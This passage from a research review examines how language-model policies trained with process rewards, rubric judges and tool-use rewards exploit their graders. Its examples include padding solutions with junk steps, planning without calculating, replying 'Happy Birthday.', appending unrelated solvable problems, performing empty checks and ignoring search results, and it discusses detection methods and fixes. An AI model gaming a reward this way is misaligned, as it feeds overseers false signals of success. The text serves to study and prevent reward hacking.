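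Agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out code directly, so the experiment only covers writing new tests. Some of the compared runs also used different software versions. Still, a grader that gave substantial credit for every new test file would be rewarding something with a small average effect at best. It would also encourage heavier token use, since Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens when it stopped writing new tests.

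### Rewarding checks during training

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether verification deserves credit. The researchers used a method they call RIVER to train agents that work through a computer's command line. They first looked for behaviors that predicted success, then changed the training reward to encourage or discourage the two best predictors.

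They measured 12 habits in the agents' runs on four benchmarks. For each habit, they calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a prediction based on the habit ranks a random successful run above a random failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A prediction based on all 12 habits together had an AUC of 0.735.

| Habit | AUC | Associated with | Change to training | Change in habit | Change in benchmark scores |
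|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking before finishing | 0.632 | Success | Reward | More checking | No gain |
| Repeating commands | 0.631 | Failure | Penalty | Less repetition | Noticeable gain |

The two habits predicted success almost equally well, but only one was worth training on. Yao and colleagues conclude that verification correlates with success but doesn't directly cause it, and they kept only the penalty in their final method.

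The reward and the penalty both entered training through the advantage. The algorithm was GRPO with an outcome reward, and the researchers added a small term $s_{i,t}$ for the turn that contains token $t$ of attempt $i$:

$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = A_i + s_{i,t}$$

The added term for repetition was −0.05 on each token of a repetitive turn, with a limit of 0.15 per run. It was added after the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the division could not magnify it. However, if every attempt at a task fails, $A_i$ is zero for all of them and the policy learns only from the added term. A reward for checking, added the same way, would then encourage checks in failed runs.

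The final method raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's average score from 12.5 before reinforcement learning to 19.4. The penalty may not account for most of that gain, because the agent also learned from outcome rewards on carefully filtered tasks. The final scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across three seeds. If the runs that rewarded checking varied as much, a gain of about one point could have gone unnoticed.

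### Useless checks or empty checks

The RIVER result could plausibly mean that the checks agents make before finishing don't help. It could also mean that useful checks do help, but the reward taught the policy to make empty ones.

The correlation that led Yao and colleagues to reward checking is weaker evidence than it looks. Their rule records a check if at least one of the agent's last three commands before declaring the task done was read-only. Because this is a yes-or-no feature, its AUC of 0.632 means that checks were about 26 percentage points more common in successful runs than in failed ones. But an agent that runs out of time or turns never declares the task done, so its run is recorded as both unchecked and failed. These unfinished runs create some of the correlation, even if checks are worthless.

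The rule also makes the second reading quite plausible. It counts commands such as listing a folder or displaying a file as checks, even if the output is unrelated to the task and the agent doesn't respond to it. A policy can therefore earn the reward by listing a folder just before it finishes, which takes little extra work and barely changes its chance of success. If many of the additional checks were like this, the experiment would find no gain even if the agent's original checks were useful.

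A small experiment shows that a model can easily produce the form of a check without carrying one out. Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, gave models a seven-step verification protocol and asked them to assess reports with flawed reasoning. With the protocol, all 60 responses from the four larger models contained the section headings Yin looked for, but only one carried out a real diagnostic check. Without the protocol, no response had the headings, and again one carried out a check. The experiment used only three reports and two AI raters, and some responses made useful criticisms that didn't count as diagnostic checks. It also tested prompts rather than training, so it makes the second reading more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

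The published RIVER results give the frequency of checks and the benchmark scores, which are consistent with both readings. Researchers could test the readings by comparing checks by agents trained with and without the reward. If the reward produced empty checks, checks by agents trained with it should reveal fewer problems and lead to fewer corrections. Researchers could also replay runs from just before a check, hide the check's output in half of them, and compare the success rates. If hiding the output of the original agents' checks made no difference, that would support the first reading.

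On either reading, the reward went to a feature that predicted success without increasing it, so the credit was spurious. A grader should ignore final checks if they are useless. But if the reward led the agent to make empty checks, a grader could still usefully reward checks whose results were uncertain and affected what the agent did.

The penalty for repetition may have worked because it was more closely tied to whether a step helps the agent succeed. Yao and colleagues' rule flags a turn only if both the command and its output closely resemble those of an earlier turn, which usually means that the agent learned nothing new. The rule would probably flag step 5 of the leap-year run. Repetition also uses up turns, and agents had at most 16 in each training run. A policy could have avoided the penalty by rewording its commands, but the improvement in scores suggests that it did more than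 that.

### Checks that cannot reveal anything

In another experiment, from *Redundant Checks Before Action* (Yin, 2026), the check is known not to help. An agent has to open a simulated door with one of several keys. It receives a list showing which key currently works, with instructions stating that the list is up to date. The agent can open the door immediately or first use an inspection tool, which only repeats the information in the list.

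Yin ran 48 versions of the task under several conditions. When the conversation began with the task, the agent inspected the key first in 14 of the 48 sessions. It never inspected the key first when the task followed an unrelated exchange, in which the user remarked that penguins are birds and the assistant replied "Understood". The agent opened the door in every session, and it used the same key in both sessions of each pair. In three of the 14 sessions where it inspected the key, it named the working key before inspecting it.

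A grader that rewards verification would score the 14 sessions with an inspection higher, although they took an extra call to reach the same result. An outcome reward would score them the same as the others. Checking was also a poor sign of care, because an irrelevant remark was enough to stop the agent from doing it. The order of the tools in the menu had a similar effect in a follow-up with two working keys. The agent inspected first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first, but in only 1 of 12 when the opening tool was.

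Checks can cause sessions to fail if the surrounding system handles them badly. In a variant where the agent had to open a door and carry a key, the system allowed only one call at a time. When the agent requested two inspections at once, the system rejected the requests and ended the session. This happened in 11 of 24 sessions with a locked door and 1 of 24 with an unlocked one, and all 12 failed.

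These results come from one model in an artificial task where checking can't help. They show that agents make useless checks and that success rates can fail to reveal them. They don't measure how often checks are useless in real work, where a file may have changed or an edit may not have been saved.

### The case that verification helps

The best-known evidence that verification habits help comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models started at a similar level and received the same reinforcement learning, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen often checked its results and abandoned approaches that weren't working, which Llama rarely did.

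To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on example solutions that displayed them. Llama then improved at least as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. Examples with the same habits but wrong answers worked just as well. With examples of the same length filled with placeholder text, accuracy stayed at about 30% to 35%, so extra length alone can't explain the improvement.

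This is good evidence that some reasoning habits are valuable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of verification. Every set of examples that taught specific habits included backtracking (abandoning an approach that has failed). One set taught backtracking alone, and another taught it with verification. Checking is useful in Countdown because a player who sees a wrong total knows to try something else. The policy in the RIVER experiment, however, could earn its reward without responding to what it found.

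Reinforcement learning also strengthened verification and backtracking in the Llama model that had learned all four habits under study, but weakened the other two, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. This suggests that verification and backtracking were useful, although Soubki and colleagues showed that a habit can also spread merely because it accompanies success.

Later in training, Qwen stopped writing whether its totals were too high or too low and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It still used the results of its attempts, but a grader that looked for explicit statements of verification would have scored these solutions lower and discouraged a change that did no apparent harm.

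*REAgent* (2026) similarly reports that tests written by language models can substantially improve the repair of software issues even when many of the tests are wrong. Between 23% and 46% of its tests were correct, compared with 13% for a simpler method. The paper counts a set of tests as correct only if it reproduces the original bug and passes once the right fix is in place. Such tests can show the agent whether its fix works, which merely creating a test file does not guarantee.

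In mathematics, checking an answer seems to help a little. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight reasoning models on five benchmarks. They located each possible answer a model reached and treated everything after the first as reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Given these gains, a grader would be wrong to give reflections no credit.

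Training on reflections had a larger benefit, mainly because it improved the models' first answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on correct solutions cut off at different points, from the first appearance of an answer to the sixth, while keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the longest solutions were 4.05 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for 0.3. The researchers suggest that reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

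This makes it harder to judge credit by step effects. Deleting a confirming reflection from a solution would usually leave the answer unchanged, so the step effect would be close to zero, but training on such reflections can still make a model better at new problems. However, the experiment used fine-tuning on finished solutions, so it doesn't show that rewarding a policy for each reflection would have the same benefit.

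The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Across problems, reflection would therefore tend to accompany correct answers even if it never corrected a mistake, so a PRM could learn to reward it, as with the routine check in the earlier example.

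## Training experiments in mathematics: what policies learn from step scores

Mathematics is a convenient setting for testing whether policies exploit a grader's weaknesses during training, because a program can check final answers. Researchers can therefore log a policy's true accuracy alongside its reward, even if the answers are not used in training.

### Correct steps that nobody needed

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, with a reward for each correct final answer plus a PRM's score for every step. They trained the PRM on hard continuation labels, as in *Math-Shepherd*. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

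| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 |
| Correct answers only | 30.58 |
| Correct answers and PRM scores | 11.16 after one epoch |
| Correct answers and normalized PRM scores | 29.66 after two epochs, 12.36 after five |
| Correct answers and PRM scores with both corrections | 31.44 |

The step scores reduced the policy's accuracy to less than half its level before training. The run rewarded only for correct answers shows that the step scores caused this drop.

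The policy learned to write many tiny steps. One solution, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, opens with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Much later, some steps consist of an emoji or the word "nothing", which scored 0.20 and 0.13. The solution's total reward was 146.42, of which a correct answer could have supplied at most 5.

The PRM's scores were defensible, since understanding the pattern is not a mistake and the junk steps at the end scored low. But the algorithm summed the rewards, so forty junk steps at 0.13 each would total 5.2, more than the reward for a correct answer.

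Gao and colleagues confirmed this without using a policy. They took reference solutions and either appended nonsense steps or repeated a step from the middle. The padded versions received far more reward than the originals, and they still scored higher when each step carried a fixed penalty.

They then tried two corrections, Clipping and Delta. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so steps that score below the threshold get a negative reward and all others get zero. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's own, so a solution's step rewards add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow. Together, the two corrections stopped the collapse, but accuracy ended only 0.86 points above training on correct answers alone. Gains on five other models were also mostly small when the models gave their most probable answers.

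### Valuing a solution by its weakest step

Training on summed step scores can collapse even with a better PRM. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues, and it scored slightly higher on ProcessBench than the best previously reported PRM. They then used its summed scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. Training collapsed at update 25 (an update is one round of sampling attempts and adjusting the policy). The model's average score on five benchmarks fell from 39.5 before training to about 30 by update 80. Adding true outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

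One attempt from training shows what went wrong. Its first three steps plan the solution, and the other six carry it out, some of them incorrectly according to the PRM. The table shows each step's return before the algorithm subtracts a baseline. Training uses the return to raise or lower that step's probability.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
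| Summed scores | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Weakest-step rule | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

When step scores are summed, planning steps become more probable and solution steps less probable. The policy gets more reward if it plans and then stops, so it learned to do that. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps under headings about which identities to consider and how to combine the results, but never calculated anything. A plan contains little that a PRM could mark as wrong, whereas every calculation risks a low score.

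Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a rule that values a solution by its weakest step. If $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, $n$ is the number of steps and $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the return is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one shares the blame for it, and later steps don't count. In practice, the method multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, which approximates the minimum and needs no other change to the training code. The approximation in the table is loose, but it still gives the largest reduction to step 5, the first that the PRM marked as wrong. The rule also keeps returns within the range of a single score, so the maximum return is no higher for a long solution than for a short one.

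The policy found two other ways to fail. In one, it wrote the entire solution as a single step. This was caused by an early version of the algorithm, not by the PRM. The algorithm used the average step reward as a baseline and subtracted it once for every step in the attempt. Suppose two attempts both have a total reward of 0.8 and the average is 0.1. An attempt with two steps keeps 0.6, while one with eight steps keeps nothing. Blank lines marked the boundaries between steps, so the policy stopped writing them. In the published example, it put an isosceles triangle in the wrong place on its coordinate grid and gave a median as $\sqrt{545}$ instead of 30, all in a single step. A different baseline removed the incentive to write fewer steps.

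In the other failure, the policy wrote no solution and answered mathematics problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. Such a phrase contains no mathematical error, and the PRM scores each step using only the text up to that step, so the score cannot reflect whether a solution follows. The weakest-step rule does not prevent this, because a response without mathematics has no weak step. The failure occurred in every experiment that used PRM scores as the only reward. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B it began at update 270, much later than the collapse under summation.

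The table compares three rewards, the first and last of which use the weakest-step rule. The figures are average scores on the five benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | PRM only | True outcomes only | PRM, plus true outcomes for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

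A policy can improve a good deal from PRM scores before it learns to exploit them. With the PRM, the policy needed only about 30% as many updates to reach a given accuracy on MATH-500. Adding a few hundred known answers kept training stable for longer and raised the scores further.

These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which hides the later collapse of the PRM-only runs. The 4-point lead of the combined reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 questions, where it scored 82.5 and the PRM alone scored 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, the averages are 46.0 and 45.4. In a test of the weighting formula, the five scores for the combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B are identical to those in the main results for the PRM alone, so one set is probably mislabelled.

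Training could still collapse when the policy was also rewarded for correct final answers. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in such a run on Qwen2.5-7B, it collapsed at update 365. Four updates earlier, the policy had begun to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so the answer checker rewarded them. Withholding the reward from solutions with a high repetition score hardly helped, because the policy switched to near-synonyms, which the score did not detect.

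### Splitting steps, merging them and changing the subject

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a PRM in *ScalePRM* that works more like a model judge. It is a 14-billion-parameter language model that writes a rationale and a verdict for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several ways of turning these verdicts into a reward, and the policy learned a different exploit for each.

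One reward combined the share of steps marked correct with the final verdict $y$, which is 1 or 0. If the PRM marks $k$ of $n$ steps correct,

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

If three of a solution's four steps are correct, its share of correct steps is 0.75. If the policy splits each correct step into three and leaves the wrong one alone, nine of ten steps are correct and the share rises to 0.9, even though the mathematics is the same and the mistake is still there.

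Splitting steps raises the reward by only 0.06, but GRPO can turn that into a large advantage. Suppose four attempts at a problem all fail, and two of them split their steps. The rewards are 0.30, 0.30, 0.36 and 0.36, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Under a plain outcome reward, an attempt would get the same +1 advantage for solving a problem that half the attempts solve.

The number of steps rose with the reward during training. The policy solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 at update 270, reaching the right answer both times. The longer solution begins by stating that one must understand the problem and the notation, then spends several steps explaining what each number represents. Splitting steps doesn't raise the reward when the PRM has marked every step correct, so the policy may have learned to split them on problems it got wrong and then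 done the same on problems it got right. Of the four rewards that Rahman and colleagues compared, this one gave the lowest accuracy. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) points out the same weakness in a method that recognizes steps by the literal words "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on.

Another reward divided each step's verdict by the number of steps, so each step of a correct ten-step solution earned 0.1, while the only step of a correct one-step solution earned 1. Under this reward, the policy did the opposite and put its whole solution inside a single pair of step tags.

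The most damaging exploit arose when the reward was only the PRM's final verdict, without step scores. The policy learned to attempt the problem, give an answer, and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. Asked in one case how many minutes a walk took, it answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½, twice, and received the full reward of 1.0. Training rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, and test accuracy fell to nearly zero. A grader trained to give only a final verdict was also exploited, but not until about update 400.

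A format rule stopped this by rewarding only responses with exactly one answer and no text after it. With the rule in place, training on the final verdict brought the policy to an average of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on the true answers. Step verdicts can also help. On three of the benchmarks, a method that ignored steps whose verdict disagreed with the result of the attempt reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, this method also led to ever longer solutions, in which the PRM found few of the errors.

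Crude rewards don't always lead to padding. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one reward gave 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, whatever they contained. The policy wrote about six lines per grade-school problem, and its correct solutions had more lines and more arithmetic than its wrong ones. But lines beyond the third added nothing to the bonus, and a reward without such a limit is much easier to exploit.

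### High reward and almost no correct answers

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition, with PRM scores as the only reward. When the scores came from the smallest Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems.

The Qwen PRM's scores had barely changed when GPT-4o reworded solutions, but training a policy on them raised the reward to 1.0 within 100 updates and reduced accuracy to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen PRM detects errors, and the reward was the lowest step score, so a solution that made no claims was the safest. This failure is nearly the same as "Happy Birthday." and resembles the empty openers that a model judge accepted in the run by Zhao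 and colleagues.

In the Skywork run, the policy still wrote mathematics. To find out what had raised the reward, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy attempt problems from the 2025 AIME, then reworded its solutions while keeping the content.

| Solutions | Mean PRM score |
|---|---|
| From the policy before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| From the trained policy | 0.641 |

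Training raised the PRM's score by 0.395, and rewording the solutions removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. The paper attributes this share to style. The remaining 57% hardly reflects better reasoning, since accuracy stayed near zero during training. Rewording keeps a solution's structure, approximate length and choice of topics, any of which could have raised the PRM's score. The 43% is therefore better read as the share of the gain that depended on exact wording than as the entire spurious share.

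Even that interpretation depends on rewording having little effect on the scores of ordinary solutions. In the earlier test of Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM, rewording lowered scores by only 0.02 on average, but the training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, which was much easier to mislead with optimized strings of tokens. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions as well would have shown whether the effect was also small for this model.

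The set-up also made failure likely. A 1.5-billion-parameter model can barely solve AIME problems. When all its attempts at a problem are wrong, correctness can't earn any of them a higher reward, so training reinforces whatever other differences raise the score. The policy also saw the same few problems repeatedly, and the experiment had no comparison run with outcome rewards. The experiment therefore shows that these PRMs gave high scores to worthless solutions and that ordinary training led the policy to produce them. It is weak evidence about how a capable policy would behave on problems it can sometimes solve.

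### A rubric judge and a sudden collapse

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide that evidence in *PAPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 problems, spread evenly from trivial to very hard. They prompted GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to judge the quality of each solution's reasoning against a reference solution and score it 1, 0.5 or 0. The judge scored whole solutions, so the experiment tests a reward for the reasoning process but not scores for separate steps.

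When the judge's score was the only reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0% by update 300. After that, accuracy stopped improving and solutions grew longer, eventually averaging about 6,500 tokens. Beyond update 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates, while the reward approached its maximum.

Tan and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which the judge gives some credit to a long solution with a wrong answer, GRPO turns that credit into a positive advantage if the other attempts scored lower, and the policy then writes more solutions of the kind the judge misjudges. They say this is consistent with what they saw, but not proven. The judge's context window may also have contributed. It held 8,192 tokens, which had to fit the rubric, the problem, the reference solution, the response and the judge's own analysis, so a response of 6,500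 tokens left little room for the rest.

One problem given to the collapsed policy asks for all positive integers $n$ such that $n^2+1$ divides $n!+1$. In each of three attempts, the policy set up the condition and checked small cases. After 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, it switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and confidently concluded that the answer was 2. A policy trained on correct answers solved the problem all three times. The collapsed policy often still answered easier problems correctly, so the unrelated exercise seems to be filler it wrote when it could not make progress. Rahman and colleagues had seen the same behavior with a different grader. Here it occurred even though the judge had a reference solution to compare with.

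### Scoring the process only when the answer is right

The remedy in *PAPO* is to let the judge compare only solutions with correct answers. Each attempt gets two advantages, which are added together:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + A_i^{\text{proc}}$$

The outcome advantage $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage for a correct or incorrect answer. The process advantage $A_i^{\text{proc}}$ compares the judge's score with the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct attempts only. It is zero for wrong answers and for a correct answer if no other attempt is correct.

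Suppose three of four attempts are correct, and the judge gives them 1, 1 and 0.5.

| Attempt | Outcome advantage | Process advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, scored 1 (two attempts) | +0.58 | +0.71 | +1.28 |
| Correct, scored 0.5 | +0.58 | −1.41 | −0.84 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

A wrong answer can no longer gain reward from a high process score. *H$^2$R* (2026) similarly blocks process rewards for wrong answers. Without the block, 34.2% of the wrong answers received high process scores.

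The method raised peak accuracy on OlympiadBench from 46.3% with outcome rewards to 51.3%, and it improved results in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six benchmarks. Multiplying the judge's score by the outcome reward also prevents the collapse, but it reached only 46.7%. The judge's score has much influence only because the two parts are normalized separately.

Tan and colleagues also replaced the judge's score with signals that do not assess the reasoning. They again measured results on OlympiadBench, using matched runs of 1,090 updates.

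| Signal added to the outcome reward | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| Judge's score, correct answers only | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Random three-level score, correct answers only | 42.4 | 37.4 |
| Length, correct answers only | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| Length, all answers | 43.1 | 1.7 |

These controls are the best evidence in any of the training studies that a grader's scores can contain useful information about reasoning. If the judge had only been measuring length, its run should have resembled the length run, which improved briefly and then declined. In the last row, rewarding length among all answers produced much the same collapse as using the judge alone, which supports the idea that length caused the collapse.

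However, the remedy gives the judge more influence as training proceeds. When every attempt at a problem is correct, the outcome advantages are all zero, and only the judge's scores distinguish the attempts. For example, if the judge gives seven of eight correct attempts a score of 1 and the other 0.5, the lower-scoring attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. The share of groups with an active process advantage rose from about 30% to 70% during training. The policy's solutions grew to about 4,600 tokens, compared with at most about 1,700 when the scores were multiplied.

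### Whether the extra checks are useful

The policy trained with the judge also checked its answers more often than the outcome-trained policy did. On OlympiadBench problems that both solved, 47.7% of its solutions contained an explicit check, compared with 22.7% of the other policy's. Tan and colleagues describe this as a habit of self-verification that makes the policy's answers more robust.

The comparison can't show that the checks helped the policy reach correct answers, because it includes only problems that both policies solved. It does show that the judge's scores changed how the policy writes, but the figures would be the same if the policy had only learned to appear careful.

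Some evidence suggests that the checks policies learn to add at the end of solutions are for display. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that correct answers on MATH-500 very rarely come with invalid reasoning, so a process score has few real errors to penalize. The judge in *PAPO* scored 332 correct solutions to those problems and gave 245 of them full marks, 76 half marks and only 11 zero. Its rubric gives half marks for minor errors or omitted details, and requires steps that are "executed properly and clearly demonstrated" for full marks. Among correct answers, the judge may therefore often have rewarded fuller presentation, and a check at the end makes a solution look more complete.

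However, the judge doesn't seem to have given checks much undue credit. In the same sample, its average score was 0.88 for solutions with verification phrases and 0.84 for those without. Three human annotators gave 0.86 and 0.83, so the judge's gap was only about 0.01 larger than theirs. But these solutions came from the policy before training, and the judge may have given more undue credit to the checks that training produced.

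The checks also look better than those the RIVER experiment rewarded in command-line agents, which could be as simple as listing a folder. In the published example, the policy solves a logarithmic equation, obtains $x = 9$, and substitutes 9 into the original equation, which would have exposed a wrong answer.

The checks probably serve some purpose, but nothing links them to the 5-point gain in accuracy. The other published comparison suggests that the gain came from more systematic work on the solution. On a problem that asks how many pairs of positive integers satisfy an equation, the outcome-trained policy rejected a valid pair for a nonsensical reason, while the judge-trained policy listed all 12 candidates and tested each one. A final check played no part in this difference.

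### How to notice the exploit early

The longer runs tend to go through the same three phases. In the first, reward and accuracy rise together. In the second, the form of the solutions changes, and accuracy levels off while reward keeps rising. In the third, accuracy collapses, often within a few updates. The first phase was nearly absent in the runs with summed scores and in those on AIME problems, which the policy could not solve to begin with.

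| Reward | Early sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers plus summed PRM scores | More and shorter steps | Accuracy below the starting level after one epoch |
| Weakest-step PRM score alone | True accuracy falls as the reward rises, from update 270 | Polite phrases or empty responses |
| Share of correct steps plus final verdict | Step count rises with the reward | 39 steps where 19 had been enough |
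| Final verdict without a format rule | Text after the answer | Reward of 1.0, accuracy near zero |
| Lowest score from the Qwen PRM | Reward of 1.0 within 100 updates | One sentence for every problem |
| Rubric judge alone | Length rises from update 300 | Collapse after update 600 |

Length is easy to monitor, but an alarm has to detect both increases and decreases, because some exploits make solutions longer and others reduce them to a sentence. The time available to respond also varies. It was about 300 updates in the rubric judge's run, whereas repetitive solutions ruined the run by Cheng and colleagues in about five. They saved a checkpoint only every 50 updates, so a monitor has to examine the attempts in each batch to be much use against such a fast failure.

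The most reliable sign that a policy is exploiting its reward is a gap between the reward and true accuracy on problems with known answers. Cheng and colleagues tracked this gap even when they trained on PRM scores alone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where the reward came from a model's answers to questions about each solution, accuracy dropped late in training while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Stopping when validation accuracy peaked would have avoided the collapse but would not have fixed the evaluator's weakness.

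Developers can misread the cause of a gap between reward and accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. After the run collapsed, the developers suspected that a length limit was cutting off answers and doubled it, but the collapse recurred because it was caused by the form of the reward.

When the right answers are unknown, a second judge can be used in their place. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family re-score the policy's answers every 20 updates, and tracks how many criteria only the training judge marks as satisfied. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) test detection methods by giving a judge a known bias, so they can identify when the policy starts to exploit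 it.

However, a second judge that uses the same rubric can miss the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), frontier models compared a policy's answers to medical questions before and after training. They preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when judging without it.

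## Training experiments with agents that use tools

An agent's steps are actions, such as searching the web or running a test. Rerunning a passing test usually leaves the code unchanged, whereas a useless step in a written solution can introduce a mistake or lead the policy away from the answer. The rerun also adds a real test result to the record, so a judge that ignores the agent's claims and looks only at its actions will still find a test that ran and passed.

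Such calls cost the agent very little, even when developers penalize length. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a small coding agent with a reward for passing each task's tests and, in later rounds, a penalty for long runs. The penalty counts the text that the agent writes but not the output of its tools. If the agent writes $n$ tokens in a successful run and the first $N$ are free, a run longer than $N$ earns

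$$R = 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For an agent that has written 20,000 tokens, a 40-token command that reruns the tests lowers the reward by only $0.002\alpha$, even if the output is thousands of tokens long.

### Searches that the agent does not use

Research agents answer questions by searching the web and other sources over several steps. Training usually rewards them for a correct answer and for correctly formatted tool calls, whether or not they used what they found. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines tool-call hacking as earning high rewards of this kind while the agent's reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return.

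They describe two forms. In one, an agent keeps using the same tool or pattern of calls, whatever the question requires. In the other, its calls have no influence on its reasoning or answer.

To study the first form, they retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with more tools. The retrained agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser, which opens the pages that a search finds. This doesn't prove that the agent was exploiting its reward, because search results include short extracts that may be enough to answer many questions. The retrained agent scored lower than the original on five of seven benchmarks, but never by more than 3.2 points as rated by a model judge. DeepResearcher did have trouble choosing tools. When the researchers added a deliberately irrelevant one, its score on a set of biomedical questions fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

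For the second form, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next question. This is a good test of whether a step's result matters, since the agent makes the same call and only the result changes. Ma and colleagues say the behaviour was consistent across queries, but they publish only one example and no rates.

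Their remedy requires the agent to state after each tool call whether the results were helpful and, if so, to cite the passages it relies on. The final reward is the average of three parts:

- **Citations.** Each statement earns +1 if it is consistent and cites passages that exist, and −1 otherwise. The score is the average over the steps.
- **Dependence on evidence.** The researchers change the search results and measure how much the agent's verdict changes.
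- **The answer.** Early in training, this part mainly reflects a model judge's rating of how well the cited evidence supports the answer. It shifts towards correctness as the agent improves.

For the second part, let $q$ be the probability that the agent labels the results helpful, and let $q'$ be that probability after the researchers change the text. If the agent labeled the results helpful, the researchers replace the passages it cited with unrelated text, and the reward is $q - q'$. The reward is 0.7 if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and zero if it stays at 0.9. If the agent labeled the results unhelpful, the researchers insert an invented passage that seems relevant, and the reward is $q' - q$.

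This reward comes close to measuring a step's effect during training, but it measures the effect on the agent's verdict rather than on its success. An agent could learn to say yes whenever the passages fit the topic, then answer from memory. The reward also credits the agent for calling invented passages helpful, even though they may be false.

The citation reward creates a new incentive to search even when the agent can already answer the question. An agent that answers immediately gets zero for citations. If it first makes a useless search and correctly reports that the results did not help, it gets +1, which adds one third to the final reward. A correct answer can't add more than that. Further useless searches add nothing, because the citation score is an average. Most of the benchmark questions probably do need a search.

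The agent trained with these rewards scored 4.2 to 10.6 points higher than the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven benchmarks, and it spread its calls more evenly across the tools. When its search result contained only the word "content", it reported that it had found nothing relevant and tried another tool. The irrelevant tool lowered its biomedical score by only 1.7 points, from 45.6 to 43.9.

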